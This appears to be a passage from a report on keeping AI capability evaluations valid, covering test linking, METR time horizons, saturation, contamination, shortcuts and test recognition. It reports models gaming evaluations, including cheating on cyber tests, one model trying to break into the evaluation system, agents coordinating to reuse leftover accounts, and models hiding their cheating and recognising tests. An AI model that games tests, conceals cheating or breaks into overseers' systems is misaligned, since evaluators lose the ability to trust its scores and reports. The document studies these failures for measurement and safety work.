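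Attacks by criminals provide better evidence of who uses AI and how than simulations do. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

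Evaluators should include cheap open models with ordinary attack tools in their tests, because some criminals use them. They should also pay more attention to weakly defended targets, and to whether a model succeeds at least once, since attackers can keep trying. Access is also resold illegally, so a company that screens its customers may not know who is using an account. Tests of its safeguards should include someone who has bought access from a legitimate customer.

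The report is much weaker evidence about the most dangerous capabilities. Investigators see only detected attacks, and skilled attackers are harder to detect. Attacks may also have increased because more criminals are using AI, without any change in what the best models can do. It would be a mistake to relax a threshold because nobody has yet seen an attack that reaches it.

### Systems that learn in use

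The triggers so far are mostly designed for systems that stay the same until somebody changes them. But an agent may keep notes from one job and use them in the next, and a company could keep training a model on the work the model does for customers. There would then be no release date to prompt a new test, and two customers who started with identical systems might have very different ones a month later.

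Muncaster reports that during AISI's incident, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. Other agents found and used them. The models hadn't changed, but the later agents had help that the earlier ones lacked, so their runs weren't really separate attempts by the same system.

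The closest thing to a rule for this in Anthropic's version 2.2 covers changes made by other people. The company left some headroom below its thresholds in case someone altered a model through its fine-tuning products, or stole it and trained it further, in the months after testing. Anthropic admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. Headroom could also allow for learning in use, but evaluators would need to know roughly how fast the system learns.

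Evaluators could measure how much a system improves with use by testing a copy, giving it a month's worth of realistic jobs, and testing it again. They should repeat this with a copy that an expert deliberately trains in the dangerous skill, because an attacker might do the same. They should also run each test on a fresh copy and discard it afterwards, or the system may do better the second time only because it remembers the questions. If a month of practice let the system complete tasks 1.4 times as long, the alert level would have to fall from 8.4 hours to 6 hours.

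A system might go on learning after that month, so the company also needs a limit based on use, such as the number of jobs completed or the amount of stored notes. When a system reaches the limit, the company would test it again or restore the version it last tested. Customers won't like losing what their agents have learned, and the company will be tempted to raise the limit whenever they complain. It should set the limit before release and raise it only after testing a system that has reached the proposed new limit.

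## Keeping results comparable when the tests change

A company may have to change a test before using it again, because models now solve every task or some of the answers have leaked. A higher score could then come from a better model or an easier test. People who test schoolchildren have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI evaluators, and in 1986 it spoiled a whole round of results in the United States.

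### The 1986 reading scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track how well the country's children learn. Its 1986 reading results showed large falls among 9- and 17-year-olds since 1984. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 13-year-olds had improved slightly over the same period, which made a real national decline harder to believe. According to Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, nothing like this seemed to have happened in NAEP's 18-year history, and an investigation delayed the results by at least four months.

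The staff had changed several things about the test at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) describes a new definition of the age groups, a move from three testing periods in the school year to one in spring, and an assessment covering four subjects. None of these changes seems likely to make a reading question harder.

A panel of experts nevertheless blamed changes in the test's design and administration, as Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*. Most of the panel thought these changes might have lowered the scores of poorer students and pulled down the average. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard education professor on the panel, disagreed and argued that the declines were real.

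To find out, NAEP tested pupils again in 1988. The report on the investigation, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and was back at its 1984 level by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). So Chall was right that reading had declined, but by much less than the scores had suggested. The large falls probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The report described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP left the 1986 scores out of its trend.

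Reusing old tasks may not be enough to keep an AI test comparable. NAEP reused its old questions, but the scores still changed because the context around those questions had changed. Moving an old task to a new scaffold may likewise change an AI model's score.

The report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. NAEP went on to run two tests side by side. It kept one as unchanged as possible to measure the long-term trend, and updated the other as schools changed what they taught. When NAEP has had to change its procedures, such as when it moved from paper to tablets, it has run bridge studies, in which similar groups of pupils take the old and new versions in the same period. If the groups are large and similar enough, any difference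 between their scores comes from the test.

Having two tests can confuse people. Mother Jones' *Is Our Kids Learning, Revisited* describes a disagreement between two commentators about whether American children were reading better. One used the long-term test results for younger pupils since the mid-1970s, and the other used the main test results for eighth graders since 2002, so they could both have been right. AI evaluators who publish both a frozen series and an updated one should therefore say which one a decision depends on.

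NAEP's frozen test stayed useful for decades because children's average reading ability at a given age changes slowly. A frozen AI test may last only a year or two before the best models solve nearly all of it. So evaluators have to keep moving to new tests and need a way to express the new scores on the old scale.

### Linking two tests

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for working out how able the test-takers are and how hard the tasks are from the same set of results. In its simplest version, each model has one number for ability and each task has one number for difficulty. The chance that the model completes the task is

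P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every prediction the same. When evaluators fit the formula to a new test, they therefore get numbers on a new scale. They can't compare an ability of 1.2 on the new scale with a threshold on the old one until they know how far apart the two zeros are.

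Anchor tasks, which evaluators keep unchanged in both versions, supply this information. Suppose there are five of them.

| Anchor task | Old difficulty | New estimate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| E | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Four of the tasks give a shift of 0.6, meaning evaluators should add 0.6 to a number on the new scale to convert it to the old scale. The fifth, task E, has leaked. Models that have seen its answer solve it easily, so it now looks no harder than task D. If the evaluators don't notice and average all five shifts, they get 0.8.

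Suppose the company must strengthen its safeguards once a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of difficulty 2.0 on the old scale. Its latest model scores 1.2 on the new scale.

- With all five anchors, the model's ability on the old scale is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. Its chance on the task is 50%, so it meets the threshold.
- With the four sound anchors, its ability is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. Its chance is 1 / (1 + exp(0.2)), or 45%, so it doesn't.

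The model meets the threshold only because of the leak, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. A broken anchor can cause the opposite error and hide a dangerous model. If a software update had broken one of task E's tools, so that its new difficulty came out at 2.4, the average shift would be only 0.4 and the model's chance would appear to be 40%.

Using the median shift instead of the mean would give 0.6 in both cases, and nobody would have to decide what had gone wrong with task E. But the median also fails if three of the five tasks have leaked. If all five had leaked to the same degree, their shifts would be identical and the table wouldn't reveal the leak. Evaluators can reduce this risk by taking anchors from several sources, keeping them private, and checking directly for leaks, which the next section covers.

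The company in this example would be right to drop task E, but dropping it also spares the company expensive safeguards. The evaluators should therefore say beforehand which anchors they will drop, for instance any whose shift is more than 0.5 from the median, and apply the rule whichever way it moves the result.

Evaluators should also be cautious about a gap as small as the one between 45% and 50%. If a model makes ten attempts at each of four tasks and succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its estimated ability is 1/√(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.3 in log-odds. That is larger than the gap between 45% and 50%, which is 0.2 on the same scale.

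Even that is too optimistic, because repeated attempts at one task aren't independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when an AI attempted the same task several times, it got the same result every time in 83% of cases. The expected figure under a standard fit that treats attempts as independent was about 60%. Evaluators who want a precise link should therefore add more anchor tasks before adding more attempts.

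The formula also assumes that the tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for every model, which is only roughly true of AI. Astra is far better than Sol at turning software flaws into attacks but hardly any better at evading detection, so an evaluator whose anchors were mostly evasion tasks would see almost no difference between them. The anchors need to cover the same mix of skills as the test.

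### METR's time horizon, from 1.0 to 1.1

METR has published an unusually full record of what happened when it changed a well-known AI test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, and the model is usually several times faster. METR's test isn't specifically about dangerous capabilities, though it includes some cybersecurity tasks.

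METR fits a curve for each model that is close to the formula above:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. So log *h* replaces ability and log *t* replaces difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people rather than estimating it from the AIs' results. This gives the scale an easily understood unit and a fixed zero, so in principle METR doesn't need anchor tasks to line up an old version of the test with a new one. But two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so the choice of tasks still affects the result.

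Evaluators calculate a doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. If the line rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, the horizon has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months.

Version 1.0 came out in March 2025 with 170 tasks. For version 1.1, released in early 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. It mostly removed or changed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat. These are good reasons to revise a test regardless of how models score on it. METR also more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, although it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

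*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks in both versions. METR left 102 of these unchanged. For 13 of the other 53, it revised only the estimate of how long a person takes, so the AIs faced the same task as before. That gives 115 possible anchors, many more than most evaluators will have.

METR then reran 14 of the 33 models it had tested under version 1.0. It skipped some because they were far behind the best models when they came out, but others were no longer available or no longer worked with its scaffold. NAEP doesn't have this problem. A company that wants to link its tests in future should keep its old models and the software needed to run them in working order.

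| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models stayed in the same order, and most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. But the estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones. If METR had rerun only GPT-4, the new test would have looked much harder than the old one, and if it had rerun only GPT-5, much easier. A bridge study therefore needs weak, middling and strong models, because one correction may not work for all of them.

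This pattern also made progress look faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to use version 1.0 results for the earliest models, so that figure was unlikely to change much. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

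The choice of version can change decisions. The alert levels in the previous section used a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 109 days. With a doubling time of 89 days, a company that waits six months for its next results would have to lower its alert level from 8.4 hours to about 6.4.

METR had changed its software at the same time, moving from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system built by the AI Security Institute. To find out how much this contributed, it ran some models on both sets of tasks with both systems. These are the resulting time horizons in minutes:

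| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell by 17% when METR changed the software, but on the new tasks it hardly moved. Changing the tasks raised the horizon whichever software METR used. METR could therefore conclude that the new tasks caused most of the change and the new software relatively little. With only the first and last columns, it would have seen o3's horizon rise from 94 minutes to 119 without knowing why.

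OpenAI's reworked capture-the-flag tests lack such a link, although rerunning a few old models would not take a huge amount of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that testing a model usually takes at least one or two weeks. Linking two versions of an uplift study would be much more expensive, because the evaluators would have to recruit enough people to assign some to each version.

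### Errors and choices in the analysis

The estimates can change even when the tasks don't. In March 2026, METR found that its software had been penalising steep curves by mistake, so every curve came out too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the time horizon. Fixing this cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

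METR recorded the correction in a public log and publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders could check that the mistake was real. A company that corrected its own test in its own favour would also need to let outsiders repeat the calculation.

Other choices are harder to call right or wrong. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. It fell even though the altered results were strictly better, because the occasional failures on easy tasks had kept the curve shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) had described a similar oddity, in which improving at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

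Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a handful of optimisation tasks, which the model is unusually good at, and METR thinks it may just show how much a few tasks can affect the result. The drop could also suggest that the model had been trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't.

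The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people take within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this uncertainty and for people's failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

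The trend is steadier than the horizons because an error that makes every human time too long by the same factor also makes every horizon too long by that factor, but doesn't change the slope of the line. The doubling time can be wrong if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause such an error, and the public data can't rule this out. Changing the tasks for version 1.1 also shifted the doubling time.

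This is reassuring for forecasters, but a capability threshold usually depends on the level. If a company has to act when its models reach 40 hours, a factor of 2.3 either way means the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

### Whether an hour always means the same thing

METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in task length as an equal step in difficulty. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced log *t* in the formula with a flexible curve, so that the AIs' successes and failures determined how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, allows for similarities between related tasks, and stops repeated attempts from counting as independent evidence. This version is a form of the one-parameter model because all the AIs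 share the same slope.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. For an AI, a 20-minute task is often not much harder than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though METR's chart shows them as equal steps. On all 12 measures they used, their curves were better than a straight line at predicting results on unseen tasks. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the choice of curve made almost no difference.

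This helps explain METR's table. The largest percentage fall between the versions, GPT-4's drop from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, is inside the flat region, so a small difference in measured ability could have produced it. That drop helped make the trend since 2023 steeper, so some of the apparent acceleration between versions may come from the scale rather than from AI.

Nguyen and Fithian also looked at the ability numbers without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). So METR's chart may be a good measure of ability even where it's a poor measure of how long a task an AI can do. An evaluator can use either number to tell whether one model is better than another, but needs the conversion to be right if their threshold is in hours.

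They warn against assuming the pattern will continue for longer tasks. The current tasks take humans up to about 30 hours, and beyond that the curve could flatten again or become much steeper. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes a human whenever a test grows, because a straight-line fit can't show a bend.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks to METR's test that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, AIs had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who didn't consider any of them useful. In another, AIs graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

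Evaluators can extend an old programming scale by adding longer tasks, and can check the extension with anchors and bridge studies. Judgement is a different skill, and it would be clearer to track it in its own series, even though that series would start with very little history. A single ability number can't describe a model that improves quickly at programming and slowly at judgement, and if evaluators averaged the two, the result would depend on how many tasks of each kind they happened to include.

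### Combined indices

Evaluators can combine many tests into one index instead of linking one test to its replacement. Ho and colleagues proposed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the basis of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The method also comes from item response theory, but it assigns a difficulty to each benchmark as a whole and links benchmarks through the models that have taken them. If one group of models has taken tests X and Y, and another has taken Y and Z, evaluators can estimate how a score on X compares with a score on Z even if no model has taken both.

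Such an index can outlast any single test, so nobody has to keep one set of tasks secret and useful forever. Old benchmarks stop being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks, but evaluators can add new ones as long as enough models have taken both the old and new benchmarks.

The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that the index isn't tied to anything outside the tests. People know roughly what a 10-hour task is, but a score of 166 is meaningful only when compared with another model's score. The errors in each link also add up over a long chain. For a threshold on cyberattacks, evaluators could use the same method to build an index from cyber tests alone.

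People naturally want to turn the index back into hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from index scores with those OpenAI and Google have reported for real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do.

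That may be partly right, but the comparison combines two large jumps. One is from the index to horizons longer than METR's tasks can measure. The other is from self-contained tasks that a computer can grade to the messy work of a real company. METR had already found that AIs do worse on messier tasks. The two kinds of horizon have no tasks in common, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from each jump. To find out, OpenAI could use the same scaffold to run its models on METR's tasks and on a sample of its internal work.

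Comparisons over time now affect safety decisions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy that depends on the rate of progress rather than on a model getting a particular score. The company reaches it when overall capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has.

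Cotra relied on a METR study of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. The threshold is in the middle of that interval, so fairly small errors in comparing the two periods could change the verdict.

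METR's two versions show roughly how large such errors could be. They produced doubling times of 165 and 131 days for largely the same models, so progress looks 1.26 times as fast in version 1.1. If someone measured the earlier period with version 1.0 and the later one with version 1.1, a true speed-up of 1.6 could look like a doubling. METR used Epoch AI's index for this comparison, which avoids that mistake, but the index also changes as benchmarks are added and dropped. Anyone applying a threshold for the speed of progress should measure both periods with the same version.

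### When to declare a series broken

Sometimes the honest choice is to stop the old series and start a new one. NAEP did something similar when it left its 1986 scores out of its trend. It had a plausible explanation for why those scores fell, and the 1988 results supported it, but the explanation wasn't complete enough to correct the scores.

A good way to test a link is to leave out each anchor in turn and recalculate the verdict. In the worked example, the model meets the threshold if the evaluators leave out any one of the sound tasks, but misses it if they leave out task E. When the verdict depends on one task, the link is too weak to support that verdict. The evaluators could try to find out what happened to the task, or strengthen the link by running more models on both versions. If they can do neither, they should declare a break.

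A series of tests can also stop giving precise results for newer models even if nobody changes it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the longest tasks. A company can't use that interval to determine whether its model has passed a 40-hour threshold. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This was right because the chart remained useful for older models and readers knew where to stop trusting it. Evaluators of a dangerous capability should set such a limit before they need it, for instance by declaring that they won't use the test to clear a model once the upper end of the interval passes the threshold.

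The case for a break is strongest when the new test measures a different skill, as with METR's judgement tasks, or when the models' order changes in a bridge study, because adjusting the scale can't correct for either. But when METR moved from 1.0 to 1.1, the order stayed the same, most of the old tasks were kept unchanged, and METR could say roughly where the differences came from. It was reasonable to keep the name, add a version number and publish both sets of estimates.

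After a break in the series, evaluators should keep the old results available and run several older models on the new test, so that the new series starts with more than one data point. They should then set the new threshold from the original claim about who could do what harm. Converting the old threshold would rely on the link between old and new scores that they have just decided not to trust.

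This takes time, and a company may need to decide about a model before the work is finished. If the old series had already put the model over the threshold, the safeguards should stay in place until the new test gives good evidence that they aren't needed. Otherwise, a company whose model had just crossed a threshold could drop the safeguards by finding something wrong with its own test.

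## Checking that a score still measures the capability

Even a perfect link between an old test and a new one shows only that the two tests agree. Evaluators can still be wrong about a model, because both tests may have stopped measuring the capability. For example, a model can score well because it memorized the answers, or badly because it refused to give them.

Some errors overstate what a model can do and others understate it, so evaluators who look for only one kind will bias the result. For example, OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge has an indicative threshold of 80%, based on experts' answers. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. That is an upper bound, since Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong, but a company that ignored the refusals would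 have placed the model well below the threshold.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar and colleagues found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). The usual sign is a cluster of scores near the top, although refusals can hide saturation by lowering scores. OpenAI thinks its tacit-knowledge test may be saturated despite a score of 63%.

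Saturation does the most damage to tests for ruling out a danger, because a test that every new model passes can't rule the danger out.

When models reach perfect scores, the easiest fix is to report average success rates as well. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gives full credit for a vulnerability if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code on the target, so models with perfect scores may still differ in how often they succeed. Reporting averages keeps the evaluation informative for a while, but eventually evaluators need harder tasks.

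Hard tasks take a long time to write and check, so researchers have tried to learn more from existing ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October, tests whether transcripts of models solving easy tasks can predict how well they will do on hard ones. The researchers simulated saturation with already released models. They took the tasks that the three best models of one six-month period had all solved and collected transcripts of the next period's models solving them. An AI judge compared these with transcripts from older models of known ability. Every transcript showed a correct solution, so the judge couldn't simply count mistakes. The researchers then compared the resulting ability estimates with the newer models' results on the harder tasks.

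For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error of the estimates was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. That is 5.3 times smaller, but the baseline was weak because it assumed that each new model was only as good as the average older one. A simple trend line might have beaten it too. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, removing the records of tool use roughly quadrupled the error, so evaluators who use this method need complete logs.

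The method failed badly on the reasoning models that arrived in early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. The judge underestimated the reasoning models' ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If those units work like the ones in the previous section, a reasoning model with a predicted 50% chance of solving a task would actually have an 89–95% chance. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only about halved the error.

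So the method can miss a real jump in ability just when a new kind of model appears. Evaluators could reasonably run a full test earlier than planned if the transcripts suggest a jump, but they shouldn't conclude that a model is safe because the transcripts suggest none.

### Contamination

Contamination, in which a test's tasks or answers get into a model's training data, usually overstates capability. One sign is a much better score on old public tasks than on new ones, and another is the model's use of information the task didn't provide. OpenAI saw the second sign in an ExploitBench task. Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 flaw and failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to break in.

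After Astra's perfect score, OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on 20 newer flaws, using what it calls an internal port of ExploitBench. All 20 became public after Astra's training data ended, so Astra's lead over Sol can't come from remembering them. During the tests, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had written about, which is even better evidence that it wasn't relying on memory.

The comparison can't show how much contamination inflated the original 100% score. If Astra did worse on the new flaws, that might be because it could no longer rely on memory or because the new flaws are harder. Sol's results can't distinguish between these explanations, because its training data is recent enough to include many of the old flaws too. OpenAI would need results from a model whose training data ended before either set became public. If that model also did worse on the new set, the new set is probably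 harder.

Twenty tasks is also a small sample. If a model succeeded on 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be roughly 56% to 94%. All 20 flaws are in the same piece of browser software, so results on the port are weak evidence about other targets.

Whether contamination matters depends on the claim. A model that remembers old attacks would help someone attack a company that hasn't updated its browsers, so for that threat, Astra's memory is part of the danger. But OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns flaws that nobody knows about yet, and remembering old attacks is poor evidence that a model can find new flaws.

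A port repairs the test only for a while, because those 20 flaws may be contaminated too once companies train models on data from after the summer of 2026. Tasks that evaluators never publish should last longer. OpenAI's newer biology tests, for instance, use unpublished laboratory results. Evaluators can also check how a model succeeded. ExploitGym, another set of hacking challenges, counts a success only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw.

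### Shortcuts

A model can also score highly on a new, difficult test without using the skill the test is supposed to measure. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say a test has protocol validity if a model needs the intended capability to succeed. The protocol is everything between the task and the score, including the files and tools available to the model, the feedback it gets and the way the grader works.

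They describe the failure as a chain with three links. The protocol exposes a shortcut, the model exploits it, and the score then misleads people about what the model can do. They measure the damage by the gap

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

where *S*(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and *S*(intended) is the score on the same task without it.

In one example, a program has to work out from data which variables cause which others. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A program that used this order scored 0.639, while one that didn't scored 0.018, so *G*, the difference between the two scores, was 0.621. Nobody reading the program would have noticed anything wrong without knowing how the data had been generated.

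Evaluators need to check each step between what a model does and the score it receives. If a model opens a file containing the answers but doesn't use them, its score is still valid. A score can also be misleading when the model hasn't exploited anything. On one benchmark, the grader gave full marks to an empty submission, for a *G* of 1.00.

OpenAI found a shortcut in one of its biology tests, which gave models sets of five proteins and asked them to pick out those that bind to a target. Each set contained exactly one. OpenAI hadn't told the models this, but some early versions inferred it from a label in the test environment that included the words "single_true". Guessing one protein per set would score about 20% on average, and OpenAI's threshold was only 30%. Astra scored 0%, so the leak doesn't seem to have helped it, but OpenAI still retired the test.

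### An audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues built HackDetect, a tool that looks for these chains in the records of finished runs. It collects the task's rules, the log, the submitted work and the grader's output, and picks out events that might matter. An AI judge, usually GPT-5.5, then decides for each event whether the protocol exposed a shortcut, whether the model used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result. The judge must cite its evidence, and the tool rejects any citation that doesn't match the records.

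Auditors examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found misleading scores in 431 of them (18%). Most were in Frontier Science, a set of research questions, where 331 of the 494 audited runs (67%) had misleading scores. In most of these, the model had found the scientific paper behind the question and copied its solution. AutoLab, a much smaller set, had a similar rate (24 of 36 runs). The rate across the other benchmarks was about 4%, and the auditors found no misleading scores in five sets of runs.

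These figures don't measure how common shortcuts are in general. For Frontier Science, the auditors looked only at runs that had passed, and for five other benchmarks, only at runs that already seemed suspicious. Four of the five sets with no problems are internal test suites, which outsiders would struggle to check.

*G* could be measured in only five cases, and it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The lowest value was for Frontier Science, where runs that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The runs that found the paper may also have been better in other ways, so a fairer comparison would rerun the same model with the paper blocked. Still, a gap of this size could easily put a model's score over a threshold.

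On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, the AI judge caught 29 of the 38 in which the model had copied a source (recall 0.76) and wrongly flagged 2 others (precision 0.94). Because it missed more copied solutions than it falsely reported, the real number may be higher than the audit suggests.

The judge's precision of 0.94 depends on how common copying is. The judge wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 honest solutions. If it flagged the same share of honest runs on a benchmark where 1% of runs take a shortcut, about 96% of its flags would be wrong. Its false-alarm rate must be much lower on some benchmarks, because it flagged none of the 820 runs in the five clean sets. Evaluators should still have people check a sample of its verdicts on each new test, including runs it passed.

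### Cheating on cyber tests

Models also take shortcuts in tests of dangerous capabilities. In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating on cyber evaluations had tried to cheat. It tested five models, with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be 67 of its 475 runs.

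AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the scope of the task. Shao and colleagues use a broader test, because a model can follow the rules and still get a misleading score. For instance, many tasks allow web searches, but the score is misleading if the model finds the answer online. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found three cases of this when GPT-5 attempted the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, and one case for o3. It found none for the other nine models it checked.

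Asking a model is a poor way to find out whether it cheated. AISI says that models didn't reliably admit to cheating and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. CAISI has AI reviewers compare each transcript with a rubric of known cheating risks for the benchmark. This lets CAISI review far more transcripts than people could read, but the rubric may miss new ways of cheating.

Evaluators should also check that every task is solvable. CyberScoop reports that AISI once gave a model a task that was impossible because it was misconfigured. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. An impossible task understates capability, because even a perfect model fails it, and it may encourage cheating.

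When evaluators find that a model took a shortcut, they should discard the score but keep the log. If a model breaks into the grading system, its score doesn't show that it can do the assigned task, but the log may show that it can break into a computer system, which is the ability a cyber test is meant to measure.

The fix depends on the flaw the protocol revealed. If models can find the answers online, evaluators can remove details that identify the source, and if models can reach the grading files, evaluators can move them to a separate machine. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, agents, surrounding software or grader, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

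### Models that recognise a test

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

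Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so these results don't show that a model would notice a test unprompted or act differently if it did. A different mix of conversations could also change which model looks best at spotting tests, because all the models judged real conversations with Claude to be more natural than those with other AIs.

Evaluators can read a model's reasoning to see whether it recognises a test without being prompted. In OpenAI's simulation of everyday coding work at the company, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found rates of 41.1% at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum in its own scenarios. These figures are probably underestimates, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

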